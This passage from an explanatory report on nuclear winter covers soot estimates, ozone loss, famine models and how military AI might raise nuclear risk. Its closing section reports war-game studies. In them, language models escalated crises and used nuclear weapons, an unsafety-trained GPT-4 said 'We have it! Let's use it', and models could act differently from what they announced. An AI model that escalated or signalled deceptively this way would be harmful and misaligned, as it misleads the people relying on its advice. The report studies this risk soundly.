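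The weather also made a large difference to how high the smoke rose. When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat that can push the smoke several kilometres higher. According to the National Academies, Wagman's plumes were much lower when the air held half as much moisture, and strong winds also kept them lower by mixing in cooler air. The same attack could therefore have very different effects on a still, humid day and on a dry, windy one.

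The amount of smoke reaching the stratosphere depends mainly on how much fuel the target holds per square metre, and estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for a firestorm. US cities average 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, but a 1982 study of typical American cities put their centres at roughly 230 to 630 kilograms. In Washington, fuel per person varies from 3 to 38 tonnes between types of district, so a single figure of 11 tonnes per person can be badly wrong for a particular target.

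Even Hiroshima's fuel load is uncertain. Robock and Zambri used 160 kilograms per square metre, while a 1965 estimate gives 39. If the lower figure applied to all 100 fires, Toon's other inputs would give 0.8 Tg of smoke. But Hiroshima did have a firestorm, so the lower figure would also mean that a firestorm can form with 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Surveys of the flammable material in and between buildings in Karachi or Delhi would probably narrow the dispute more than another climate model.

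### What wildfire smoke shows

Large forest fires provide the best observations of how smoke behaves at high altitude. In August 2017, fires in western Canada put about 0.3 Tg of smoke into the lower stratosphere. A 2019 study in *Science*, whose authors included Toon and Robock, reported that sunlight heated the smoke and made it rise from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months. Satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Only about 2% of the smoke was soot, and most of the rest was organic material.

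Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose even higher. The National Academies compare three estimates of the mass of particles in the stratosphere: 0.4 Tg (from Khaykin and colleagues), 0.9 Tg and 2.1 Tg. The range shows how hard it is to measure the mass of smoke, even with satellites.

Smoke that is only 2% soot can climb more than 10 kilometres in sunlight, so smoke from burning oil and plastic, which would contain more soot, should rise at least as well. Some nuclear war simulations overestimate the rise by treating the smoke as pure soot, which heats up faster and climbs higher than a realistic mixture. Organic material in smoke also reacts with ozone. The Canadian smoke disappeared 40% faster than a standard model predicted, which the study attributed to these reactions.

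The Australian fires give less support to the assumption that 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimated that the fires emitted about 7.5 Tg of particles and that 28% of this reached the stratosphere, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 55%.

The two percentages also measure different things. Toon's 80% is the share of soot that survives rain inside a powerful column of rising air. The Australian 28% includes smoke from weaker fires that never produced such a column, and it would probably be higher if it covered only the most intense week. The 28% is therefore a better guide to a war with many weak fires than to one in which every bomb starts a firestorm.

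More direct evidence about rain comes from comparing smoke particles with carbon monoxide, a gas that fires also produce but that rain does not wash out. When rain removes particles, the ratio of particles to gas falls. Toon and colleagues report a ratio of 5 to 20 near forest fires, in the units researchers use. Smoke from Canadian fires in the stratosphere over Florida had a ratio of about 7, so it had probably lost few particles on the way up. But smoke that had passed through tropical storms far from its source had a ratio of about 1.

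Smoke therefore seems to escape rain fairly well if it rises quickly in a dense plume, but poorly if it spreads out in the lower air first. Fresh soot also repels water, but starts to attract it within a day or two as other substances coat the particles. These observations support Toon's assumption for intense fires, though researchers who study forest smoke in the stratosphere observe only the smoke that reached it.

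Forest, grass and farm fires put about 1.9 to 3.9 Tg of soot into the air each year, according to the two estimates in the National Academies report. That is not far below the 5 Tg from the nuclear war in the first table, but most of it stays below the stratosphere and comes down within weeks.

### What the National Academies did and did not settle

In their June 2025 review, the National Academies proposed four scenarios as starting points for future research but gave no probabilities for them. "Urban" warheads explode in or next to a town of more than 100,000 people.

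| Scenario | Warheads | Urban warheads | Total yield of urban warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 88,000 kilotons |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 84,000 kilotons |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 400 kilotons |
| Single warhead as a demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The National Academies committee found that a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, because some weapons would be in reserve or under repair, an enemy would destroy others, some would fail, and leaders would probably escalate in stages. Some earlier studies had assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal. The committee's scenarios are therefore much smaller than those of the 1980s, when one US study considered about 25,000 explosions.

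But the choice of targets affects the smoke more than the assumption about half the arsenal. In the India and Pakistan scenario, 130 of the 150 warheads explode outside urban areas. If the burned area is proportional to the yield and all other inputs come from the first table, the 20 urban warheads would put about 1.3 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. That assumes they hit crowded districts, though some might hit the edge of a town. Toon's targets and the committee's are both assumptions, and neither group has access to Indian or Pakistani war plans.

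The table also shows why the number of warheads is a poor measure of the danger. The US-China scenario has a fifth as many warheads as the US-Russia scenario, but nearly the same explosive power over urban areas. It might produce somewhat less smoke, because more of its urban warheads explode at or near the ground, where a bomb sets a smaller area on fire.

A rough calculation for the largest scenario gives a very wide range, depending on the fuel load. Toon and colleagues say that a 150-kiloton explosion can ignite about 100 square kilometres, so 88,000 kilotons could ignite about 59,000 square kilometres if none of the fires overlapped. At the average fuel load of US cities, and with Toon's figures for soot production and removal by rain, the fires would put 13 to 20 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, though much of it might stay lower because the fuel load is too small for firestorms. At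 120 kilograms per square metre, which Toon and colleagues estimate for the 50 most crowded US targets, the total would be about 110 Tg. That total is too high for bombs that burn large areas of suburb, but it shows how a war between the largest nuclear powers could approach the 150 Tg used in some studies of famine.

In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, published in Physics Today, Toon, Robock and Turco argued that cutting the world's arsenals to about 6% of their 1986 size would still leave far more than 6% of the environmental damage. This is persuasive for a war aimed at cities, because a few thousand warheads would be enough to burn all the largest ones, but less so if countries use most of their remaining weapons against missile silos and remote bases.

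The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not connect any of the four scenarios to a particular outcome. They consider the climate's response relatively well understood, and see the greatest uncertainties in the fires and emissions that would cause it and in how ecosystems and people would respond. The uncertainties they list for the fires are the amount and type of fuel, the effect of rubble, how high the smoke would rise, its mixture of soot and organic material, and how much of it rain would remove.

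The committee recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. This is sensible because much of the disagreement comes from groups simulating different fires. But the committee gave no estimate of its own, though it could have published a range for each scenario without a new model, using the same kind of multiplication as above. Governments therefore have a thorough list of the unknowns but no official figure for how much smoke to plan for.

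Committee members went slightly further when they presented the report. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they said that only wars with larger numbers of weapons were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, and that smaller wars might or might not, depending on the circumstances.

### Whether scientists' employers explain their views

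*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) argues that scientists' views on nuclear winter tend to differ by the type of institution they work for. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories generally doubt it. Ross traces the division to the 1980s, when the physicist Edward Teller of Livermore accused Carl Sagan of spreading propaganda.

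The answer matters to the laboratories partly for strategic reasons. If burning an enemy's cities would also ruin the attacker's harvests, a successful first strike would be suicidal, and threats to launch one would be less believable. Ross thinks the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps such a strike possible. He also complains that their scientists don't work with university researchers, who learn about the laboratories' studies from conferences and journals.

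Ross acknowledges that the university scientists also have political aims and that criticism of their work is often reasonable. His article comes from one side of the argument too, since it appeared in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for fewer nuclear weapons. The pattern he describes is real, but Livermore's own finding that soot from fuel-rich firestorms would reach the stratosphere is an important exception.

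Employers may influence which assumptions researchers find natural. A university scientist worried about the worst case may start with a crowded city centre, while someone who works with military planners may start with a missile base. Neither choice is dishonest, but with so few measurements, the choice of target can largely determine the result. Researchers can check for bias by changing the inputs and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

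The National Academies committee included people from both sides. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the committee's study. According to the National Academies, the members included Katherine Lundquist of Livermore, who co-wrote Wagman's study, and university scientists such as Susan Solomon of MIT. This mix of members may help explain why the committee avoided choosing between the rival estimates.

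The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel to examine the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war at local, regional and global scales. The panel's report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988.

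## Nuclear war: cooling, ozone loss and famine for a given amount of smoke

Researchers disagree by a factor of ten or more about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere, but much less about the effects of a given amount. Most studies assume either 5 Tg, from the 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan, or 150 Tg, from a war in which the United States and Russia explode 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each over cities. The results below show what would follow if these wars produced that much soot, which is uncertain.

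### Sunlight, temperature and rainfall

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, put 150 Tg of soot into WACCM4, a detailed climate model, and compared the result with a 2007 run on an older model. In both runs, the soot entered the upper troposphere over the United States and Russia during one week in May. In the newer model, sunlight heated the soot, which made some of it rise to 80 kilometres. The soot covered most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and reached the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks.

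For the first six months the ground received only 30% to 40% of its normal sunlight. In the newer model, sunlight stayed below 40% of normal for three years and took about ten years to recover. The average global temperature fell by more than 7°C in the first year and by about 9°C at the coldest point. During the last ice age, 20,000 years ago, the world was about 5°C colder than it is now.

Land cools faster than the sea, which stores far more heat. North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers. Iowa had only one frost-free day in two years. The growing season, measured as the longest run of frost-free days, shrank to less than 50 days across much of the interior of the United States and less than 25 days everywhere in Russia. Up to 15 years later, after the soot had gone, the world was still 0.5 to 1°C colder than before the war because the oceans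 warmed slowly and sea ice had spread.

The Arctic was an exception. Its first two winters were milder than usual, though still below freezing, because the heated stratosphere strengthened the winds around the pole, which drew in warmer air from the Atlantic.

Rainfall decreased because weaker sunlight evaporates less water. At its lowest, it was 58% below normal in the newer model and 47% below in the older one. The Asian summer monsoon failed because the land cooled more than the sea, and in the newer model it did not return for at least seven years. Some deserts became wetter.

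The effects of 5 Tg of smoke are much milder. Cropland cools by up to 1.5°C on average, compared with 14.8°C for 150 Tg. A cooling of 1.5°C is about equal to all the warming since the 19th century, but it would happen within a couple of years.

### How far the models agree

The National Academies compared several models and found that, for amounts up to about 5 Tg, each teragram of soot in the stratosphere reduces sunlight at the ground by 2.7 ± 0.2 watts per square metre. The models agree very closely for this subject. Sunlight at the ground normally averages roughly 160 to 185 watts per square metre, so 5 Tg would block about 7% or 8% of it.

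Larger amounts of soot have less effect per teragram, because soot can't block light that other soot has already absorbed. On the curve that the National Academies fitted to the models, 75 Tg blocks almost 90% as much sunlight as 150 Tg. Even if the soot estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is twice too high, as some critics think, on this curve the war would still cause a nuclear winter, though a shorter one. In the run by Coupe and colleagues, half of the soot falls out in about two and a half years, so starting with half as much would make the recovery come roughly that much sooner.

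The models disagree much more about how long soot stays in the atmosphere, measured as the time it takes for the amount to fall to 37% of its initial value. For 5 Tg, a model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave two to three years, while Mills and colleagues calculated 8.7 years in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014). After five years, about 0.7 Tg would be left with the shorter lifetime and 2.8 Tg with the longer one, so harvests could be bad for a few years or for a decade.

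The estimate is long partly because Mills and colleagues kept the soot particles at a fixed size. Real particles collide and form larger clumps, which fall faster. Coupe and colleagues included this clumping, and less than 2 Tg of the 150 Tg of soot remained after ten years, compared with 19 Tg in the older model. The clumps also blocked more light while they were in the air, so the cold was more severe at first but ended sooner.

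Most of these runs used pure soot, which no real fire produces. In the first year, adding 15 Tg of organic smoke to 5 Tg of soot reduced sunlight by a further 20% in one model and a further 75% in another. Agreement at 150 Tg is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in 2019 there were only two comprehensive simulations of that war, and Robock worked on both.

### How hot soot destroys ozone

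Sunlight makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules to form O₃. Other reactions destroy it all the time, often with the help of a catalyst, a substance that comes out of the reaction unchanged and can repeat it many times. Nitric oxide (NO) is one example:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Several of the reactions that destroy ozone speed up in hot air, and even 5 Tg of soot can heat parts of the stratosphere by more than 50°C. With 150 Tg, the soot also blocks the sunlight needed to make new ozone. The cold boundary below the stratosphere normally freezes out most water vapour, but more gets through when soot warms the boundary, and sunlight breaks the vapour into other catalysts of ozone loss.

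Bardeen and colleagues simulated both wars in 2021 and found that 5 Tg of smoke would destroy about 25% of the world's ozone, which would take 12 years to recover. The larger war's 150 Tg would destroy up to 75%, and the loss would last 15 years. Scientists in the 1980s had expected nitrogen oxides from the fireballs to cause most of the damage. Today's warheads are smaller, and in the larger war their nitrogen oxides added only about 5% to the ozone loss.

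These simulations included the chlorine and bromine already in the stratosphere, which are powerful catalysts of ozone loss, but not the extra amounts that burning cities would release. Cities contain a lot of both, in plastics, flame retardants and insulation. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who helped explain the Antarctic ozone hole, proposed to study what would happen when cities burned. There was good reason to study this, but the title of the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war*, states a conclusion before the work was done.

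In *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic* (Yook and Solomon, 2025), the smoke is 70% soot and 30% organic carbon. Hydrochloric acid, a form of chlorine that is fairly harmless to ozone, can dissolve in the organic particles and react to produce forms that destroy ozone. With this chemistry, 5 Tg of soot destroys about 40% of the world's ozone instead of 25%, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The loss is about 50% over the northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives, and more than 80% over the Arctic. Yook, Solomon and Stone call the Arctic loss an ozone hole in *Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection from a Regional Nuclear Conflict* (2026).

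Observations support part of the new chemistry. After the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, the southern mid-latitudes lost 3% to 5% of their ozone, and the National Academies find strong evidence that reactions on organic particles contributed. Scaling up from those fires, they consider a mid-latitude loss of 10% to 25% plausible for 5 Tg of smoke from a nuclear war. That is at most half of Yook's figure, but the comparison is loose because the Australian smoke was only about 2.5% soot, so it heated the air far less, and because forests contain no plastic.

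The amount of chlorine is harder to check. Hydrochloric acid dissolves easily in water, so rain inside the smoke column might remove much of it. Also, nobody has sampled smoke from a burning city after it reached the stratosphere.

Ozone loss may also depend on where the smoke rises. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, used a newer version of the same family of models and found that smoke from a small war in the tropics destroyed more ozone than smoke from a larger war farther from the equator. In Bardeen's simulations, the larger war did three times as much damage as the smaller one, so ozone estimates for any particular war are still very uncertain.

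### Ultraviolet light and skin cancer

Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light through, but soot blocks it. Xu and colleagues used the simulations by Bardeen and Yook to work out which effect would be larger and how many people would die of skin cancer as a result. For each place, they multiplied the percentage change in ultraviolet exposure by a coefficient to get the percentage change in each type of skin cancer, adjusting for age and skin colour.

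After the smaller war, ozone loss almost immediately outweighs the smoke's blocking of ultraviolet light. Xu and colleagues estimate 5,300 extra skin cancer deaths worldwide over 15 years using Bardeen's simulation and 9,800 over ten years using Yook's. Over a century, the totals rise to about 21,000 and 75,000, because a few years of strong exposure raise a person's risk for life. The highest figure is close to the number of people who died of skin cancer in 2000 alone, about 72,000.

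After the larger war, soot blocks so much sunlight that the most damaging ultraviolet light at the ground falls by about 90% within six months. By the eighth or ninth year it is 40% stronger than normal, but the early drop outweighs this, and there are about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths over 15 years. The result is mainly evidence that skin cancer would matter little in such a war. The calculation uses the population in the year 2000 and assumes that bombs and hunger kill nobody and that everyone spends as much time outdoors as before.

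Part of the gap between the estimates for the smaller war also comes from their different baselines. Ultraviolet light peaks at about the same strength in both simulations, but Yook's model starts from a lower normal level, so its percentage increase is larger.

Ultraviolet damage to crops and ocean plankton could harm people much more than skin cancer. Xu and colleagues leave it for later work, and the main famine estimates don't include it either.

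### How the famine estimates work

The most widely quoted estimated death tolls for nuclear winter come from Xia and colleagues (2022). According to the summary in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

Xia and colleagues fed simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight for six wars into a global crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They used a separate model for ocean fish. They assumed that yields of other crops would fall as much as those of these four, and that livestock would decline with the grass and grain they eat. In the first five years after the smallest war, crops yielded 7% fewer calories on average. After the largest war, they yielded about 90% fewer in the third and fourth years.

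To estimate deaths from the lost food, they assumed that people would eat all the stored food in the first year and that countries would then stop trading food. Half of the grain that now feeds animals would go to people. Each country would give as many of its people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest nothing. The last column of the table shows how many people would get nothing, out of a 2010 world population of 6.7 billion.

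| Soot | Warheads | Yield of each | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

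All but the last row are wars between India and Pakistan. The "over 2 billion" figure applies only to wars with at least 250 explosions of 100 kilotons over cities, not to the 5 Tg war that most climate studies use. The National Academies' scenario has 20 much smaller explosions.

### Which assumptions drive the death toll

The assumption about trade matters most in the smaller wars. Xia and colleagues calculated that if food trade stopped with no war and no soot, countries could feed only 94.8% of the world's people from their own harvests. Roughly 350 million people would be left without food, compared with 255 million in the 5 Tg war. The war figure is lower because people in that scenario eat some of the grain otherwise fed to livestock. The world as a whole then has 13.5% more food for people than it had in 2010, despite the poorer harvest, and the people who starve live in countries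 that can't import it.

Xia and colleagues also worked out how much soot the world could withstand if everyone shared food equally across borders.

| What people do | Largest war after which everyone could eat enough |
|---|---|
| Share food equally, but keep livestock and waste 20% of food at home | 5 Tg |
| Also cut household waste to 10% | 16 Tg |
| Also end household waste | 27 Tg |
| Also eat all the grain that now feeds livestock | 47 Tg |

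For a 47 Tg war, estimates therefore range from no deaths to at least 2.5 billion, with the same weather and crop model. Neither extreme is likely. Governments would probably restrict exports, but a complete halt to food trade is implausible after a 7% loss of crops. The United States feeds so much grain to animals that it could still have plenty to export.

Sharing food would help much less after 150 Tg of smoke. By my rough calculation from the paper's figures, sharing it equally across the world with no household waste would provide about 660 kilocalories per person per day, a third of what each person needs. If a third of the world's people ate enough and the others nothing, more than 4 billion would still starve. Ending household waste without trade would reduce the death toll only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

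Food distribution within countries, by contrast, could make the death toll higher than estimated. Xia and colleagues assume that each government distributes food in the way that saves the most lives. Governments did not do this in Bengal in 1943, and one that had lost its capital city and much of its transport might do no better.

The crop losses are also less certain than the table suggests. They come from one climate model and one crop model, with a single run for each war above 5 Tg. For the 5 Tg war, six other crop models gave a somewhat larger loss on average. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, lost pollinators and ultraviolet damage, and it assumes that irrigation water never runs short. Correcting any of these would increase the projected losses. But the model also assumes that farmers plant the same crops in the same places every year. Real farmers would change what they plant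 if their crops kept freezing, which could reduce the losses.

### What adaptation could save and lost industry could cost

Farmers could switch to crops that tolerate cold, such as potatoes instead of maize, and plant more land nearer the equator. Researchers have also proposed producing food that needs little or no sunlight, by converting paper mills to make sugar from wood, growing protein-rich bacteria on natural gas, and farming seaweed. Xia and colleagues accept that such measures could save lives but doubt that people could introduce them quickly enough to help in the second year. Their doubt seems justified for factories that don't yet exist, but less so for planting potatoes or slaughtering animals to save grain.

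New Zealand is a favourable place to adapt food production to a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson use estimates that its yields would fall by about 8% after a 5 Tg war and 61% after a 150 Tg war. In their case study of the city of Palmerston North, the best crops in a nuclear winter were wheat and carrots on nearby farms, and sugar beet and spinach in gardens. After a 150 Tg war, farmers would need about two and a half times as much land to grow the same amount of wheat. New Zealand has land to spare because it normally exports most of the food it produces.

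But New Zealand also imports all its petrol and diesel, and the famine model assumes that farmers everywhere still have fuel, fertiliser and working machines. Most farmers probably would after a war in South Asia, but a war that destroyed cities across North America, Europe, Russia and China would also destroy much of the industry that makes these things. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that wheat yields would fall by 48% without industry. If that loss came on top of the 61%, New Zealand's wheat yields would be only about a fifth of normal.

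In the north, the crop losses from cold and from lost industry overlap, because a Canadian field that is frozen all summer would produce nothing even with fertiliser. Lost industry would therefore add most to the deaths in the warmer countries where climate models project some harvest. Many of those countries already depend on imports, since about two-thirds of the world's countries buy more food than they sell.

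### Radioactive fallout

Fallout is radioactive material that settles after a nuclear explosion. A bomb that explodes at ground level sucks up soil, and the heavier contaminated particles come down within about a day, often over hundreds of kilometres downwind. Their radiation can kill people who don't shelter, but it weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls to a tenth each time the age of the fallout increases sevenfold, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level an hour after the explosion. Caesium and strontium can contaminate farmland for decades, and a strike on a nuclear power station would release more of both.

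Xia and colleagues omit fallout because the worst contamination would be near the explosions, whereas soot would cool countries that were not bombed. Bombs that explode high enough to burn the widest area produce little local fallout, so the attacks that create the most soot usually don't create the most fallout. But omitting fallout makes the estimates too low for countries under attack, because survivors might have to shelter during the planting season or abandon farmland that was still warm enough for crops.

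### Extinction and the end of civilisation

In 1983, scientists led by Paul Ehrlich, including Carl Sagan, wrote that they could not exclude human extinction after a large nuclear war. Arsenals were several times larger then. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause extinction, but think it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a one in a thousand chance that nuclear war will destroy humanity's long-term potential over the next century. He based this estimate on judgement rather than calculation, and it includes a permanent collapse that some people survive.

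The climate models support the sceptics who doubt that nuclear war would cause human extinction. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs put tens of thousands of teragrams of soot into the air, and light at the ground fell below 1% of normal, too little for photosynthesis in the sea. After 150 Tg of soot, the world as a whole would still get 30% to 40% of its normal light. By Xia's figures, more than 1.3 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year after the largest war, though more would starve if farmers kept feeding the usual share of grain to their animals. Australia would do unusually well because it grows a lot of wheat, which tolerates the cooling there. Xia and colleagues expect it to attract refugees, but even if Australia were badly disrupted, humanity would be far from extinct.

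It is harder to say whether nuclear war would end civilisation. A 5 Tg war would kill tens of millions of people in South Asia and cause hunger far away, but most of the world would keep its governments, power stations and factories. A 150 Tg war would cause supply chains to collapse by any definition. The countries that make most of the world's machinery, fertiliser and medicine would lose nearly all their harvests for several years, and few of their institutions could survive that. Boyd and Wilson note that famine has often caused societies to collapse, although their own work is about how a city might avoid it. Some states in the Southern Hemisphere might last, but they would have to do without northern spare parts and medicines, perhaps for decades. No model covers whether they could rebuild, so any answer is conjecture.

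## Whether military AI makes nuclear war more likely

Once a nuclear war has started, AI makes little difference to how much smoke the burning cities produce. Its effect on the chance of a war starting could matter much more. This concern predates today's language models. The World Economic Forum (2018) described a RAND paper based on the premise that computers might upset the rules of nuclear deterrence and lead people into devastating decisions.

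Maas and colleagues list six ways this could happen, all of them hypothetical.

| Pathway | How it could lead to nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software launches weapons, or chooses their targets, without human supervision |
| Pressure on leaders | AI, or fear of an enemy's AI, leaves people less time to think |
| Supporting systems | AI fails in something that nuclear forces rely on, such as a power grid |
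| False information | Fakes mislead leaders, perhaps because a third country wants two others to fight |
| Cyberattack | Hackers using AI disrupt nuclear command systems, or seem to be about to |
| Military balance | AI finds hidden nuclear weapons, or a race for advantage puts unsafe systems into service |

A leader could start a war deliberately because AI seemed to make a successful first strike possible. But most of the pathways lead to war by mistake, through bad information, deception by a third party, or a series of human and technical failures. There is no public evidence that AI has yet contributed to a nuclear crisis in any of these ways.

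### False warnings

Nuclear forces have had dangerous false alarms without AI. In November 1979, US screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles.

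AI that interprets satellite and radar data could make similar mistakes, and an officer who is used to trusting it might be less sceptical than Petrov. Maas and colleagues also point out that adding automated safeguards can increase the overall risk by making a system more complex and harder to understand. Developers can't train warning software on real attacks, because nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at an enemy.

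Suppose a warning system checks for an attack every minute and gives a false alarm only once in a million checks. It would still give a false alarm about every two years, and because real attacks are so rare, almost every alarm would be false.

The same arithmetic shows how AI could make warnings safer. If a second system had the same error rate but used different sensors, and its errors were unrelated to the first's, both would give a false alarm in the same minute only about once in two million years. AI could help by quickly comparing many kinds of sensor data. However, two systems built on the same model or training data could easily be wrong together.

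### Less time to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take 10 to 15 minutes. Leaders who want to launch before the enemy's missiles land must decide within that time. AI could give them more of it to think. If staff took five minutes to assess a warning and software took one, the president would gain four minutes.

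The danger is greater in the conventional war that might come first. Planning software helped US forces strike Iran quickly, and in a war over Taiwan it could help them strike Chinese missile bases just as fast. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If US forces destroyed many of these missiles in a few hours, Chinese leaders might think they were losing their nuclear weapons and have little time to find out whether the US intended this. Maas and colleagues add that AI could raise this danger even if no one used it, if leaders overestimate what the enemy's systems can do.

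A country that is confident some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real before launching its own. The time pressure on its leaders therefore depends partly on whether those weapons can stay hidden.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Several nuclear states hide some of their weapons on submarines or mobile trucks. AI could help an enemy find them by searching sonar recordings and satellite images, and cheap naval drones could follow submarines for long periods. An enemy that could find every weapon might be tempted to strike first, and the country under threat might then feel pressure to launch its weapons before it lost them. Maas and colleagues note that even sending drones only to watch nuclear forces could look like preparation for an attack.

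The attacker would have to find nearly every weapon, though. If a country had eight submarines at sea and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all eight would be only 43%. One surviving submarine could still destroy dozens of cities. This calculation assumes the eight attempts are independent, but a breakthrough in detection could expose all the submarines at once. Britain and France would be more vulnerable because they usually keep only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol.

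No country has publicly shown that it can reliably track modern submarines across the open ocean. On land, Maas and colleagues cite an argument that there are too few good images of mobile missile launchers to train software to find them. Defenders can also use decoys. During the Cold War, the United States tracked many noisy Soviet submarines with networks of underwater microphones, and this didn't lead to nuclear war, although the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land.

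Being able to find weapons could also help with arms control. In 2021, researchers outside government discovered more than 200 missile silos under construction in western China by studying commercial satellite images. Software that did this work routinely could help countries check that others were keeping to a treaty. It would have little to check at present, because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

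### Fakes and hackers

Even a simple fake can reach someone in power. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The incident did not escalate, but AI now makes convincing fake video and audio cheap to produce. The main protection is that governments can check claims against their own intelligence and call each other. Both take time, so a fake would be most dangerous during a crisis.

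Maas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI in cyberattacks. That looks out of date, since Anthropic has linked the Chinese state to attacks carried out with Claude in 2025. Nuclear command systems are harder targets than ordinary companies, partly because they are isolated and old. Part of the US system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Modernising these systems could make them easier to attack. A failed attack could also be dangerous if the victim mistook spying for an attempt to disable its weapons.

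### Automated advice and the first war games

A language model is more likely to advise people in a nuclear crisis than to launch weapons itself. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if a human makes every decision. A president with ten minutes to decide will probably choose from the list of options the staff have prepared. A model could make that list worse by leaving out concessions, or better by suggesting one that tired officials had missed.

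Most of the evidence on what models would advise comes from simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large sets of these simulations. Each game lasted 14 turns and had eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model. On each turn, the model chose each nation's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten games for each of three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

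All five models escalated at first, even from the neutral start, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched them in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. But a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models safer and better at following instructions launched them in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Developers don't normally release models in this state, but Rivera and colleagues warn that people can remove safety training from a finished model fairly easily.

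Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version with a small model that had little safety training. Simple changes made the model much less aggressive. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57% and reduced the share of games with a nuclear attack from about six in ten to none. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut the average score by 48%.

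They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that users have a lot of control over such a model, but a commander could presumably use that control to get aggressive options just as easily as calmer ones. They also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, which a government under attack would care about.

### Payne's nuclear crises

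Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games: six between each pair of models, and one by each model against itself. Nine games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline built into the story.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and told only the player who had made the move.

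In all but one of the games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened an all-out attack or went further.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. A player's move caused it three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the program's accidents turned GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out war. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games but never started an all-out war.

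Deterrence worked badly in these games. After one side took a nuclear step, including threats and posturing, the other backed down only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 moves. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

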